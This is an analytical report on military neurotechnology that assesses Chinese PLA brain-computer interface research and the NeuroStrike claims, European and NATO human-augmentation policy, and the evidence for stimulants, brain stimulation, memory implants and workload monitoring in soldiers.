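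PLA authors write about both "human-machine coordination", which is ordinary teaming, and "brain-machine fusion", which would use a brain-computer interface (BCI) to carry commands and information. They discuss brain-machine fusion as a future model for command and control. General Liu Guozhi, who headed the science and technology commission of the Central Military Commission (CMC), the body that commands the PLA, predicted that "human-machine hybrid intelligence will be the highest form of future intelligence".

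Two different terms in PLA writing can both be translated as "brain control". *Naokong* (脑控) mainly means controlling a machine with brain signals. *Kongnao* (控脑), which reverses the two characters, means controlling a brain, and PLA authors discuss it as a way to attack an opponent. In English, a paper about steering a robot may therefore seem to be about a weapon.

Some of the proposals go far beyond what any existing device can do. Wu Haitao, a researcher at the Academy of Military Medical Sciences (AMMS), imagined "brain networks" that would link commanders and their units directly. Wu conceded that the technology was "far from mature" but thought it would inevitably surpass existing information systems. In the closest experiment that Kania cites, researchers at Zhejiang University used a human volunteer's brain signals to direct a rat with implanted electrodes through a maze.

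These writings are the most direct evidence of military interest. The CMC's science commission has also funded a biology program that includes military brain science and human enhancement, and Kania believes the commission launched a military counterpart to the China Brain Project. The writings are much weaker evidence of what the PLA can do. Several of the writers work in the fields they promote. The commentary from the CMC's Joint Staff Department, which Kania singles out as authoritative, was about AI for planning and decision support. She also doubted whether some of the PLA's ideas were feasible.

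Six years later, the ideas have more institutional support. In *Winning Without Fighting, Revisited* (July 2026), Landoni writes that some in the PLA once dismissed this field as the hobby of a few enthusiasts, but that a wider network of military universities and state-supported laboratories now works on it with public funding. He still warns against treating speculative concepts as operational capabilities.

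### What military laboratories publish

Published research gives a better idea of what Chinese laboratories can do. When Kania wrote, a team at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) had worked on BCIs for more than 20 years and had used EEG to operate a robot, a vehicle and a computer. A researcher at the PLA's Information Engineering University reportedly did the same with a drone or robot. Wang Changyong's group at the AMMS worked with scalp EEG and with implants in macaques. NUDT's results do not show a breakthrough in reading the brain, because they require only a cap of electrodes and a vehicle that can carry out a few simple commands.

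The fullest public count comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), working with King's College London. Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Bibliometric Analysis of China’s Non-Therapeutic Brain-Computer Interface Research*, wanted to know whether Chinese scientists were working towards cognitive enhancement as well as treatment. They proceeded as follows:

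1. They searched several databases in English and Chinese for papers on BCIs from 2020 to 2022, and found 1,562 with a Chinese affiliation.
2. Two neuroscience experts independently judged whether each paper showed "current or potential use of BCI for cognitive enhancement". They agreed on 106, and the team added 35 papers found by other means.
3. Over three more rounds, the team looked for further papers by the same authors, their co-authors and the researchers they cited. The experts removed those that were off topic, which left 663.
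4. A separate search found 346 patent records, of which 114 survived review.

The criterion was broad, so the 663 papers are not all about enhancing healthy people. A better method of cleaning up EEG, for example, has a "potential" use in enhancement even if it was developed for stroke patients. Following co-authors also favours large, well-connected groups. The finding that Chinese research is about as sophisticated as American and British work rests more on the experts' reading of the papers than on the totals.

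Hannas and colleagues deliberately excluded military applications, which limits what their data can show about the PLA. NUDT, a PLA university, still ranks tenth by first-author papers, with 24, or 3.6 per cent of the collection. Tianjin University, a civilian institution, ranks first with 95. None of the eight institutions with three or more patents belongs to the PLA. These figures cover only open research, and a military laboratory may choose not to publish or patent its most sensitive work.

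Most of the research used EEG. Max Riesenhuber, one of the two experts, called brain-controlled drones "gimmicks at this point" because manual control performs much better. He thought monitoring attention or fatigue in pilots and drivers was more practical. The collection contains many papers on detecting mental states, including a surprising number on emotion. One military advantage of such monitoring is that operators can keep both hands on the controls.

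### The NeuroStrike claims

The most alarming claims, about weapons that would disable an opponent's brain, have the weakest public evidence. Three analysts, Clarke, Lin and Eads, linked the name "NeuroStrike" to China in their June 2023 report, *Enumerating, Targeting and Collapsing the Chinese Communist Party’s NeuroStrike Program*. The Daily Wire's *New Report Warns of Brain Control Weapons Being Developed by Communist China* quotes their central claim, that the Party and the PLA are "world leaders" in weapons that attack or even control brains with microwaves or other directed energy. One version would be a handheld gun.

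Another passage in the same report weakens the claim. The three analysts also wrote, as quoted in NTD's *NeuroStrike Program Is a Core Part of the CCP’s Military Strategy*, that China "does not yet possess" the defence and industrial base for a program that would match its ambitions. Without the industry to produce such a weapon, China seems unlikely to lead the world in it.

Clarke and his co-authors describe their method in the report's subtitle as "aggregating intelligence fragments" and using network graphs. These map connections between people and institutions. A graph may show that a microwave engineer and a neuroscientist work for the same academy, which is a reason to look further, but it does not show that they have built anything or that microwaves can do what the report alleges.

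Two follow-up reports broadened the allegation. *Warfare in the Cognitive Age* (Eads, Clarke and colleagues, 2023) drew on writings by two PLA officers. In October 2024 The Washington Times (2024) covered a third report, on infrasound weapons, from the CCP BioThreats Initiative, which the newspaper describes as a think tank of former intelligence and military experts.

The suspicion has some basis. In the writings that Kania reviewed, He Fuchu, a general and former president of the AMMS, predicted "a new brain-control weaponry" that would interfere with people's consciousness. NTD, citing an earlier Washington Times story, reports that such research was a key reason for US export restrictions on the AMMS in December 2021. The prediction and the US suspicion justify watching the academy. But a working weapon would produce other evidence, such as a prototype, test results or injuries that doctors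 could link to it, and none has become public.

According to the journalist Judith Miller, a report by Robert Kadlec, a former US health official, raises the possibility that Chinese military scientists were developing the virus behind Covid-19 as a weapon against the brain. Kadlec relies on patent applications, equipment requests, research papers, emails and tips from dissidents. This evidence is indirect, and the allegation is more relevant to the dispute over the pandemic's origin than to neurotechnology.

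### How civilian work can reach the military

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing research, firms and technology between its civilian and military sectors. Kania describes several of these links in brain research. The CMC's science commission has funded work on human-machine interaction at Tsinghua University. The Academy of Military Science has a joint laboratory with Tianjin University. NUDT has co-sponsored a national BCI competition, and AMMS researchers have worked with a company that sells EEG products for attention and memory training. A chip or decoding method that a civilian team develops for patients could reach a military laboratory through any of these links.

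The policy makes such transfers easier, but it does not show that any given laboratory works for the PLA. For example, the link between the PLA and NEO, an implant and glove for people who cannot grasp a cup, is indirect. A team from a Tsinghua laboratory founded the company that makes NEO, and Tsinghua has received CMC money. But the CMC's grant was for human-machine interaction, and Tsinghua is a very large university.

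Research at the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that train staff and do research for the defence sector, is also not necessarily military. Hannas and colleagues found four papers that American scientists had written with researchers at these universities. They note that the universities' researchers collaborate extensively with the PLA, but that the PLA does not run the universities and most of their students are civilians. Research that the PLA supports directly can also be medical. Its 301 Hospital supported Nankai University's early work on placing electrodes in a blood vessel of the brain, an approach that researchers have also tested in patients.

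By this reasoning, American neurotechnology would look just as military, because many of the companies that develop implants for patients have benefited from DARPA money. Better evidence is a direct link between the laboratory and the military, such as a military grant for the project, a PLA co-author or a shared facility. Tianjin University's joint laboratory meets this standard, although its existence does not show what it has produced.

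### China's stated aims and ethics rules

Chinese officials present BCIs as a medical treatment and a source of economic growth. Zhao Jizong, a neurosurgeon quoted in the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China's Brain-Computer Interface Development Shifts into High Gear* (2026), cites more than 3.7 million people in China with spinal cord injuries, as well as patients with stroke and motor neurone disease. The approved implants fit this account. The 2025 industrial policy also promotes BCIs in manufacturing and consumer goods. In its introduction to the English translation, CSET adds surveillance to the uses the policy anticipates.

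China also has ethics rules for the field, which the science ministry published in February 2024. The National Science and Technology Ethics Commission's *Ethics Guidelines for Brain-Computer Interface Research* (2024) are not binding. They call on researchers to:

- concentrate on restoring lost functions;
- obtain written consent, and let participants withdraw at any time without conditions;
- protect brain data as private information;
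- avoid weakening people's capacity to make their own decisions.

The guidelines permit some work on enhancement, including the regulation of attention, sleep and memory, as long as the rules are strict and the benefit is clear. They define "augmentative" BCIs as non-invasive and urge moderation because the long-term effects are unknown. The guidelines treat enhancement as a secondary and risky line of research, so Hannas and colleagues overstate the case when they cite them as an unambiguous statement that China seeks cognitive enhancement.

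The guidelines do not mention military use. They neither exempt the PLA nor explain how a soldier under orders could exercise the right to withdraw, so they are a poor guide to what a military laboratory may do.

### Has anything reached the troops?

In *Cognitive Warfare*, the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics expects China to have advanced cognitive warfare capabilities within the decade, but it found no public information that China was fielding functional military BCIs. A secret program remains possible, but the finding carries some weight because the firm is otherwise worried about Chinese progress.

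The closest public evidence of military use concerns neuromodulation, not a brain link. In November 2026, the PLA's Air Force Medical University hosted an aerospace medicine conference in Xi'an. According to *New BCI and neuromodulation technologies help military pilots combat mental fatigue* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, Yang Liu of the university said that pilots train with breathing exercises and biofeedback before missions, and that a weak current through the skull can help relieve their mental fatigue between or after missions.

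Yang may have been describing routine practice, a trial or only an option that doctors have. The newspaper does not report the number of pilots, the strength of the current or any measured effect. The method's stated purpose is to restore alertness reduced by a mission, much like that of DARPA's AWARE program.

The conference also featured a system for training pilots' attention, presented among innovations in cognitive computing and non-invasive BCIs. It tracks a trainee's eyes and physiological signals, estimates workload and stress, and scores performance so the trainee can practise weak points, but the trainee does not control anything with it.

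## What are other states and NATO doing?

European defence ministries and NATO researchers have published studies, research agendas and proposed ethical limits on changing what soldiers' bodies and brains can do. Most of this work is preparatory. France's 2020 inventory, for instance, lists drugs and vaccines in military use but no implants. Governments disagree about what counts as "augmentation", which makes their policies hard to compare.

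### Britain and Germany: the soldier as a platform

In May 2021 two military planning offices, Britain's Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre and the Bundeswehr Office for Defence Planning, published a joint study of what human augmentation might make possible by 2050. They had worked on it since 2019, according to the Bundeswehr's *Human Augmentation*. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Augmentation* (2021) includes a disclaimer that it represents the two offices' views, not official policy.

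The study starts from the problem of overload and describes people as both central to war and its "weakest link". The two offices expect the side that best combines people and machines to win future wars, even against an opponent with better technology. They think armed forces have concentrated on machines and neglected people. They propose that the military treat the soldier as a "platform" and measure physical, psychological and social performance as routinely as it monitors an aircraft.

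The study recommends starting with sleep, nutrition and hydration, where better monitoring could bring large gains at low cost and with little ethical risk. It also compares 11 fields, including drugs, exoskeletons, genetics and brain interfaces. It counts the last two among the most transformative but judges both technically immature.

"Human augmentation" here means any use of science or technology to improve human performance, temporarily or permanently. Glasses count as "optimisation" because they bring eyesight up to its biological limit, and binoculars count as "enhancement" because they exceed it. By this definition every army already augments its soldiers, so a government's support for augmentation does not show that it wants brain implants.

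Two of the study's arguments are weak. It calls human augmentation "inevitable", partly because the technologies already exist. But a state that can edit genes can still refuse to edit its soldiers' genes, as a French committee had recommended the year before. The study also cites Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 overrode a warning system that had wrongly reported an American missile attack. His case is a good reason to keep people in command, but it does little to support brain interfaces, which the study predicts will speed up decisions, because Petrov averted disaster by doubting the warning system.

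According to the study, the views of ethicists and the public would be important, but governments would set the policy, and national interest might ultimately compel them to act. Drone Wars UK's *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation to fully exploit drones* (2021), an article by a campaign group, calls the study "disturbing".

Researchers from the British defence ministry and its science laboratory, writing with Dutch and Belgian colleagues, have since advised armed forces to define the task before choosing a technology (Casey, Pattyn and colleagues, 2025, *Human augmentation to deliver an enhanced and resilient people capability for Defence*). For example, before asking for an exoskeleton, planners should specify that infantry must march a long way with the equipment for an observation post, then last five days without resupply and with a limited risk of injury. The same approach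 would apply to a brain interface.

Casey and colleagues also propose twelve legal, ethical and social questions to ask from the first research through to deployment, including whether the benefits and burdens are shared fairly across units and whether society supports the technology. They complain that earlier frameworks gave decision-makers little practical help. They want the field to move from research towards operational use, and examine drugs and non-invasive brain stimulation as candidates. The article is evidence that Britain is still working on the subject, but it does not show how much the country has spent on neurotechnology since 2021.

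Germany has also worked with its allies in a Multinational Capability Development Campaign project to agree on definitions, because the partner countries had none in common (MCDC, 2021). The purpose was practical, since commanders of a joint force have to plan around the difference if one army allows a stimulant or an implant that another forbids. The joint British-German study gives the same warning about alliances.

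A 2025 study by the Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin, cited by Mantellassi and Madziwa, presents neurotechnology in its title as a "new frontier" for prosperity and security in Germany and Europe. A publication of the Austrian Ministry of Defence is more cautious, describing neuroenhancement for healthy users as still largely basic research or, where it involves addictive substances, illegal.

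### What France would permit and refuse

In January 2020 the French armed forces ministry asked its new ethics committee for advice on the "augmented soldier". The Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) covers only the next ten years, because the committee thought a thirty-year forecast would quickly go out of date.

The committee counts a technology as augmentation only if it enters the soldier's body. Vaccines and malaria tablets therefore count, while night-vision binoculars, virtual reality headsets and exoskeletons worn over the uniform do not. By this test, a cap that only records EEG would not count either. Passing a weak current through the scalp is harder to classify, because the current enters the body from a device outside it.

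Within that boundary, the committee accepts augmentation in principle and says that research "must not be inhibited", so that France does not fall behind. Under its conditions, the command has to show what an augmentation such as eye surgery would add over alternatives such as binoculars. Military doctors have to assess the risks and follow the soldier afterwards, and developers should always seek a reversible method. Soldiers must normally consent, and the military must justify any exceptions.

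The committee did not rule out brain implants as such. It treats an implant for controlling an armed drone as a possible "method of warfare", which would require a check on whether it was lawful. Its red lines and examples would exclude:

- genetic modification of soldiers;
- any cognitive augmentation that affects a soldier's free will when firing;
- a drug that stops a soldier feeling fear, compassion or doubt;
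- a weapon built into an artificial arm that the soldier cannot remove, which would prevent a return to civilian life;
- any augmentation whose side effects nobody has studied, even in an emergency and with the soldier's consent.

The rule on free will is the hardest to apply. A stimulant that keeps a pilot awake also changes their judgment, probably for the better at first and perhaps for the worse later. The opinion does not explain how to determine when helping a pilot stay alert becomes interfering with a decision to fire.

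An appendix compares these possibilities with what the French forces had in 2020. They had substances to reduce fatigue, stress and pain or heighten alertness, as well as vaccines and malaria drugs. They had no implants for tracking soldiers, controlling weapons or stimulating the brain. During the 2011 air campaign over Libya, 37 per cent of the French air force pilots took no slow-release caffeine, despite flying at night. The Defence Ethics Committee used this figure to argue that taking such substances could remain voluntary.

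The ministry published the opinion in December 2020. Bourgois (2021), in *Yes to Iron Man, No to Spiderman!*, a paper from the French military's research institute, praised it for putting France at the forefront of these questions. The title reflects the distinction, since Iron Man wears a suit and Spider-Man's body has changed. Bensaude-Vincent, Hirsch and Kostarelos (2021), two philosophers and a professor of medicine, objected in Le Monde. In *Soldat « augmenté », humain minoré*, they argued that altering combatants' human characteristics was unjustifiable, and that the question needed debate well beyond defence circles.

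### Has French policy changed?

The minister at the time, Florence Parly, said that France had no immediate plans for "invasive" technology, the BBC reported in *France to start research into 'enhanced soldiers'*. But she also said that the opinion was "not set in stone", according to The Independent.

Five years later there was little sign of change. The committee's chair, Bernard Pêcheur, appeared before a parliamentary committee in December 2025. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 27* (2025) shows that he listed the 2020 opinion among seven his committee had delivered and said that the next would deal with high-intensity combat. He did not mention a revision, although his committee had called for periodic reassessment in the opinion.

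At the same hearing, one deputy used the term "augmented soldier" more broadly, applying it to a soldier whose AI system identifies targets faster than the soldier can think. Such a system supports decisions but does not alter the body. Pêcheur answered the question as one about AI, saying that users need training in the risk of trusting such systems too much. He added that human responsibility has to mean more than a "red button", because operations may move too fast for anyone to press it.

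France's research priorities are also consistent with Parly's position. *Axes thematiques 2026*, a list of research topics from the defence procurement agency (DGA), includes the "augmented" soldier, monitoring attention and mental workload, and directing groups of robots or drones. It lists brain-machine interfaces alongside prostheses, as help for wounded soldiers. The document invites research proposals, so it does not show what any laboratory has achieved.

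### NATO: stimulating the brain

Casey and colleagues report that NATO lists biotechnology and human enhancement among its nine priority technology areas. Its most detailed work on the brain comes from a group of researchers from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, Britain and the United States. NATO provides the forum for the group, and the participating countries use their own resources.

*Neuroenhancement in Military Personnel* (2024), the final report of a NATO Science and Technology Organization group, covers six ways of stimulating the nervous system: magnetic, electrical and ultrasound stimulation through the skull, stimulation of nerves through the skin, light shone into the head, and the weak currents of cranial electrotherapy. It also reviews neurofeedback, in which people see a measure of their own brain activity and learn to regulate it. That activity can be measured with EEG, optical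 sensors or a magnetic resonance scanner, though the scanner is far too large to carry in the field.

None of these methods requires surgery, so the French opinion barely covers the techniques that NATO's researchers consider most closely. The French committee discussed neurofeedback but set it aside as peripheral, partly because it is non-invasive. If the opinion also excludes stimulation from outside the head, the rule on free will does not strictly apply to a stimulation cap that impairs a soldier's judgment, although the reason for the rule would apply just as well.

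The NATO Science and Technology Organization report ends with 17 recommendations for research and development, which show how much remains unknown. Researchers still need better models to predict the effects of stimulation, and more evidence on side effects, prolonged use and differences between people. They also need to know whether laboratory results hold in the field. The report discusses possible "zero-sum" gains, in which improving one ability impairs another, and recommends studying cases where stimulation worsens performance.

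Several members work for defence laboratories that study these methods, and three contributors came from Johns Hopkins APL, which developed one of DARPA's N3 systems. Because they have professional reasons to want the research to continue, their list of methodological weaknesses, including poor reproducibility and conflicts of interest, is more credible.

### NATO: influencing opinion

"Cognitive warfare" is a separate subject, although the name suggests devices aimed at the brain. It includes tactics such as forged videos, which reach people through ordinary sight and hearing and work only if they are believed. The stimulation methods in NATO's neuroenhancement study act on nerve tissue and require equipment on or close to the body.

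NATO's 2025 Chief Scientist report on cognitive warfare is mainly about influence. Landoni finds that the report gives advances in neuroscience a notable role but focuses on the information environment, whereas Chinese military writing treats the brain itself more directly as a military objective. Neuroscience can help counter propaganda without any device, for instance by explaining why people remember a false claim after reading the correction. NATO's interest in cognitive warfare is therefore not evidence that it is developing weapons that act on the brain.

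France's defence procurement agency, the DGA, includes influence operations and disinformation in its research priorities, under the emotional side of warfare. In a separate entry, it seeks research on weakening an adversary's movement, perception, thinking or motivation. It does not specify a method, so the entry could cover anything from dazzling lights to direct effects on the nervous system.

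### Claims about other countries

European officials often justify their research by pointing to less scrupulous rivals. The foreword to the British-German study says that potential adversaries are "already developing human augmentation capabilities". Parly said that "not everyone has our scruples", and Casey and colleagues write that some countries are known to disregard ethical, legal and social concerns. None of these statements names a country or a device. They help explain European policy but are not evidence about programs in Russia, Israel, India or South Korea.

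Mantellassi and Madziwa find that much of the research takes place in a limited number of countries, but this does not show what any one of those four states is doing. The table omits them for lack of primary evidence, though they may still have programs. It also omits Australia, which has run a trial with brain-controlled robots.

| State or body | Stated aim | Known work | Stage | Public limits |
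|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Combine people and machines better while protecting national values | Joint study with Germany; official research on augmentation; part in NATO's study | Research, with plans to move towards use | Officials propose legal, ethical and social review of each technology |
| Germany | Understand and prepare for human augmentation | Joint study with Britain; part in NATO's study | Planning and research | The joint study is not official policy and sets no binding limits |
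| France | Keep operational superiority while respecting human dignity | Research on the "augmented" soldier; brain interfaces for the wounded | Drugs in use by 2020; no implants then | Advisory red lines on genetic modification, free will when firing and unstudied side effects |
| NATO research group | Sustain or improve the performance of military personnel | Review of non-invasive stimulation and neurofeedback | Research | Recommends including ethics and safety in research and development |

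## Do drugs, brain stimulation and brain monitoring improve soldiers' performance?

Stimulant drugs can keep exhausted aircrew alert, though they seem to do much less for people who have slept. Electrical stimulation has produced striking results at one US Air Force laboratory, but reviews of the wider research find small or inconsistent effects, and two Dutch trials of nerve stimulation found no benefit. Software can estimate workload and fatigue from brain signals, but it is still unclear whether its warnings improve soldiers' performance.

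### Stimulants

Modafinil treats narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. According to the review *Fatigue in Aviation*, sleep-deprived pilots flew better after taking it, and trials also found gains in reaction speed, alertness and judgement. Most of these trials kept people awake for more than 40 hours, which gave the drug its best chance of showing an effect because participants had so much lost performance to regain. Modafinil may do little for cognition after normal sleep, so the evidence supports it as a way to restore alertness rather than to enhance cognition.

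The drug peaks in the blood two to four hours after a dose and has a half-life of about 12 to 15 hours. If a pilot takes a tablet at midnight, roughly half of the peak amount will still be in the blood the following afternoon, when the pilot may need to sleep. Headaches are the most common side effect, and some people have a racing heart or lose their appetite. Dextroamphetamine, the stimulant that DARPA's AWARE program aims to improve on, can also disturb later sleep.

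Keeping people awake for 40 hours is a poor model of an ordinary night flight. In *Effects of modafinil and caffeine on night-time vigilance of air force crewmembers*, Wingelaar-Jagt, Bottenheft and colleagues (2022) pointed out that nobody knew what a single dose of modafinil did after a shorter period awake. They gave 32 Dutch air force volunteers 200 mg of modafinil, 300 mg of caffeine or a placebo on each of three separate days, so that everyone received all three, after a median of 17 hours awake. The comparison with caffeine is important because a prescription drug should have some benefit that coffee lacks. Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues (2024) analyzed the trial further in *Comparison of effects of modafinil and caffeine on fatigue-vulnerable and fatigue-resistant aircrew*, examining whether people who tire easily also respond differently to stimulants.

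Belgian and French military researchers found that people differ in how well modafinil protects their sustained attention during sleep deprivation, and that these differences are stable (Van Cutsem, Van Puyvelde and colleagues, 2025, *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil's effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation*). Modafinil may therefore fail to help a particular pilot even if it helps on average. But if a pilot's response is stable, a doctor could test it on the ground before anyone relies on the drug in the air.

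### Current through the scalp

Transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) passes a weak, steady current through the head between electrodes. Nelson, McKinley and colleagues (2016), in *The Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation (tDCS) on Multitasking Throughput Capacity*, tested it on 20 volunteers from Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio. They placed one electrode over the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, a region involved in attention and working memory, and the other on the right upper arm. Ten people received 2 milliamps for 30 minutes. The other ten received a sham treatment, in which the current stopped after 30 seconds, long enough to produce the same tingling.

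During the session each volunteer handled four tasks on one screen for 36 minutes, and the tasks became more demanding every four minutes. The researchers measured the demand and the correct responses in bits of information per second. When the demand reached 2.0 bits per second, the stimulated group handled about 1.3, or 64 per cent of the incoming information, and the sham group handled about 1.0, or 52 per cent.

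The benefit was uneven across the four tasks:

| Task | What the volunteer did | Levels of demand with a significant benefit, out of nine |
|---|---|---|
| System monitoring | Reset lights and dials when they changed | All nine |
| Resource management | Switched tanks on and off to hold a fluid level | The lowest six |
| Targeting | Held a drifting cursor inside a circle with a joystick | The lowest two |
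| Communication | Set a radio channel to a spoken frequency | One |

These differences are very large. Across the nine levels of demand, the overall effect ranged from 1.4 to 2.8 standard deviations. Even the smallest would put the average stimulated volunteer ahead of about 92 per cent of the sham group. The gap was already present in the first four minutes, when the work was easiest, which Nelson and colleagues read as a sign that the current acts quickly. Random assignment makes a pre-existing gap of that size unlikely. Still, with only ten people in each group, it would have been useful to compare the groups' scores from the previous day's practice, which all the volunteers did without stimulation. The published results do not include that comparison. Nelson and colleagues call their results exploratory and ask for larger samples.

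Larger bodies of evidence show a much smaller effect. *Transcranial direct current stimulation combined with cognitive training for working memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) pooled 23 randomised trials in healthy adults. Everyone did the same mental training, during which some received real stimulation and the others received a sham version. The stimulated groups scored 0.19 standard deviations higher (95 per cent confidence interval 0.06 to 0.32), which means the average stimulated person did better than about 58 per cent of the sham group. The comparison with the Air Force result is rough, because these trials measured working memory after training, while the Air Force study measured multitasking under stimulation.

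In the 2026 analysis by Wang and colleagues, stimulation had a statistically significant benefit on the tasks that people had practised. On other tests of working memory, the benefit was smaller and not statistically significant. The difference between the two kinds of test was not significant either, so the analysis does not prove that the benefit is limited to practised tasks. But an air force would want stimulation to improve work that differs from the training exercise, and the evidence for that is weak.

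Multitasking is closer to what soldiers do. *Military applications of transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS) for enhanced multitasking performance* (Nadler, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) found 35 articles on the subject. Only two were specifically military, and both came from Nelson's group and used the same test. The reviewers, some of whom work for the US Army, were cautiously optimistic about stimulating the left prefrontal cortex when people do two things at once. Results for switching between tasks were contradictory. In one experiment, 1.5 milliamps over the right parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, made it easier to return to an earlier task, but in another, the same current over the same region slowed predictable switches.

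The best dose is also uncertain. One group compared 0.7, 1.0 and 2.0 milliamps and found better accuracy on paired tasks only at 1.0, half the current that Nelson and colleagues had used. In a naval warfare game, stimulating the right prefrontal cortex had no effect on strong players and even increased errors among volunteers who had started out weak, the group a commander would presumably most want to help.

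It is also unclear how the current works when it does help. Nelson and colleagues suggested that it might act partly through the trigeminal nerve, which has branches in the forehead close to the electrode and can influence a centre of alertness in the brainstem. If they are right, a device could reach the same centre through a nerve without having to push current through the skull.

### Vagus nerve stimulation and faster learning

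DARPA's Targeted Neuroplasticity Training program (TNT) set out to speed up learning by stimulating nerves outside the brain. The vagus nerve was a natural candidate because a device can reach it through the skin of the neck or the ear. The idea works as follows:

1. Electrical pulses activate fibres of the vagus nerve that lead to the brainstem.
2. The signal reaches the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of neurons that supplies much of the brain with norepinephrine, a chemical that promotes alertness.
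3. Norepinephrine makes it easier for connections between active neurons to strengthen.
4. If the trainee is practising a skill at the time, the connections involved in that skill should strengthen faster than usual.

The approach came from animal research. *Effects of online and offline trigeminal nerve stimulation on visuomotor learning* describes experiments in which researchers repeatedly paired vagus nerve stimulation with sounds or movements, and the corresponding areas of the animals' cortex reorganised.

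In people, the second step is disputed. *Neurotechnology for enhancing human operation of robotic and semi-autonomous systems*, a 2025 review, treats as well established that stimulation through the skin works via the locus coeruleus. Ravestein, Hendrikse and colleagues write in *Transcutaneous cervical vagus nerve stimulation (tcVNS) does not enhance learning and memory* (2025) that direct human evidence is lacking. Researchers have recorded indirect signs, such as pupil changes, mostly after stimulation at the ear.

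Even if the first three steps hold, better performance may not follow. In *Transcutaneous auricular vagus nerve stimulation during short‐term motor practice drives cortical plasticity* (Nakagawa and Osu, 2026), 31 healthy adults practised rotating two balls in one hand for 15 minutes. Stimulating the vagus nerve at the ear changed the motor cortex more than a sham did, but those who received it did not become any better at the task.

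The most promising military result came from the US Air Force laboratory in 2019. People learning to find vehicles in radar images did better if they received neck stimulation before and after training, and the advantage was still there 90 days later. Ravestein and colleagues tried to repeat this in the Netherlands using the same task and materials supplied by the American team. They trained 34 people for four days and tested them again 1, 30 and 60 days afterwards. The stimulated group and the comparison group both improved, but stimulation made no difference to accuracy or speed. It also did not improve sustained attention or the ability to stop an action already under way.

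Ravestein and colleagues are reluctant to call their study a failed replication and suspect that the current was too strong. They had turned it up until they could see the volunteer's lip pull down, whereas volunteers in the American study had set the level themselves. The average setting was 26 on a 40-point scale, compared with 18 in the American study. Within the stimulated group, higher settings were associated with slightly lower accuracy at finding targets, but not at spotting changes in an image. The explanation is plausible, but the team proposed it after seeing the results. A trial that randomly assigned people to different current strengths would test it properly.

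A lip pull shows that the current reached nearby motor nerves, but it doesn't confirm that the current reached the vagus nerve as intended. If it did not, the test could have missed a real benefit. Many volunteers also guessed correctly which treatment they had received, including 71 per cent of the stimulated group and 65 per cent of the sham group. This is more likely to create a false benefit than hide a real one, because people who know they have the real device may expect to do better.

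Other results are mixed. In *Cognitive function and brain activation*, 21 healthy adults received both real and sham stimulation of the neck, and showed better memory, language and attention after the real stimulation. Ravestein and colleagues cite one experiment in which ear stimulation helped people remember which name went with which face, and another in which it did not improve memory. These trials do not show that a stimulator would reliably shorten a soldier's training. The Air Force and Dutch experiments applied stimulation before and after practice, instead of during it as in the animal research.

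### Memory implants

DARPA's Restoring Active Memory (RAM) program aimed to treat veterans whose brain injuries had damaged their memory. Like the agency's research on depression, it relied on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. The patients studied lists of words and later recalled as many as they could. Researchers used recordings from the electrodes to train software to recognise patterns of brain activity that predicted whether a patient would remember a word.

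In *Closed-loop stimulation of temporal cortex rescues functional networks and improves memory*, Ezzyat, Wanda and colleagues (2018) used those predictions to control the stimulation. When the software detected that a patient was taking in a word poorly, it sent a pulse of current to the lateral temporal cortex, on the side of the brain. Patients then recalled more words. According to the review *Neuroprosthetics*, this method improved recall more consistently than stimulation that ignored the state of the brain. In another 2018 study, a team led by Robert Hampson of Wake Forest School of Medicine stimulated the hippocampus, a deeper structure that is essential for forming memories, using patterns modelled on the patient's own neural activity. The team also reported better memory.

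Later research supports the method but narrows its scope. *Functional and anatomical connectivity predict brain stimulation's mnemonic effects*, a study of 47 patients, found that memory improved specifically when the electrode lay near the bundles of fibres that connect brain regions. A 2026 analysis, *Structural and Functional Connectivity Predict the Effects of Direct Brain Stimulation*, again found better recall when the software chose the moment to stimulate the left temporal cortex.

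These gains are weak evidence that stimulation would help healthy soldiers, mainly because its effect in RAM depended on the patient's state. *Evolving Applications, Technological Challenges and Future Opportunities in Neuromodulation*, the proceedings of a conference on brain stimulation, reports that the current helped when a patient was taking in words poorly and did harm when the patient was already doing well. A healthy, alert person would probably be doing well more often and so have less to gain. The site also matters, since simpler stimulation of the hippocampus tended to make recall worse.

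The patients also differ from soldiers because epilepsy and its treatment can impair memory, so an implant may partly make up for a problem that a recruit does not have. A soldier would need brain surgery solely to receive the electrodes. Recalling a word list is also very different from remembering a route or a briefing under fire.

### Monitoring workload and fatigue

Monitoring is technically easier than stimulation because the device only has to record. To train the software, researchers record a volunteer's brain signals, speed and errors during easy and hard tasks, or when the volunteer is rested and then tired. The software learns which features of the signal accompany poor performance, such as a change in the strength of certain EEG rhythms. When similar features appear later, it estimates that the person is overloaded or losing focus. Optical sensors can also measure blood oxygen,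 which changes more slowly than EEG signals.

Signals from the same person vary from one occasion to the next even when the task stays the same, so a decoder fitted on Monday may misread the same pilot's signals on Thursday. Justin Estepp of the Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues have studied why this happens, according to an account from Wright State University. Movement, sweat and a shifting helmet add further errors outside the laboratory. Researchers try to compensate by combining several measures. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *Wearables Help Move Cognitive Workload Studies to the Field* (2025) describes a system that records EEG, brain oxygenation, heart rate, breathing, eye movements and facial expressions while people operate military equipment.

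Even an accurate monitor could give mostly false alarms, because overload is rare. Suppose a device checks a pilot once a minute on a ten-hour flight, and the pilot is overloaded for 30 of the 600 minutes. If it catches 90 per cent of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others, it will give 27 correct alarms and 57 false ones. These rates are invented, but the same problem arises in detecting any rare condition. If each alarm handed a task to the aircraft's automation, the pilot would often lose the task unnecessarily.

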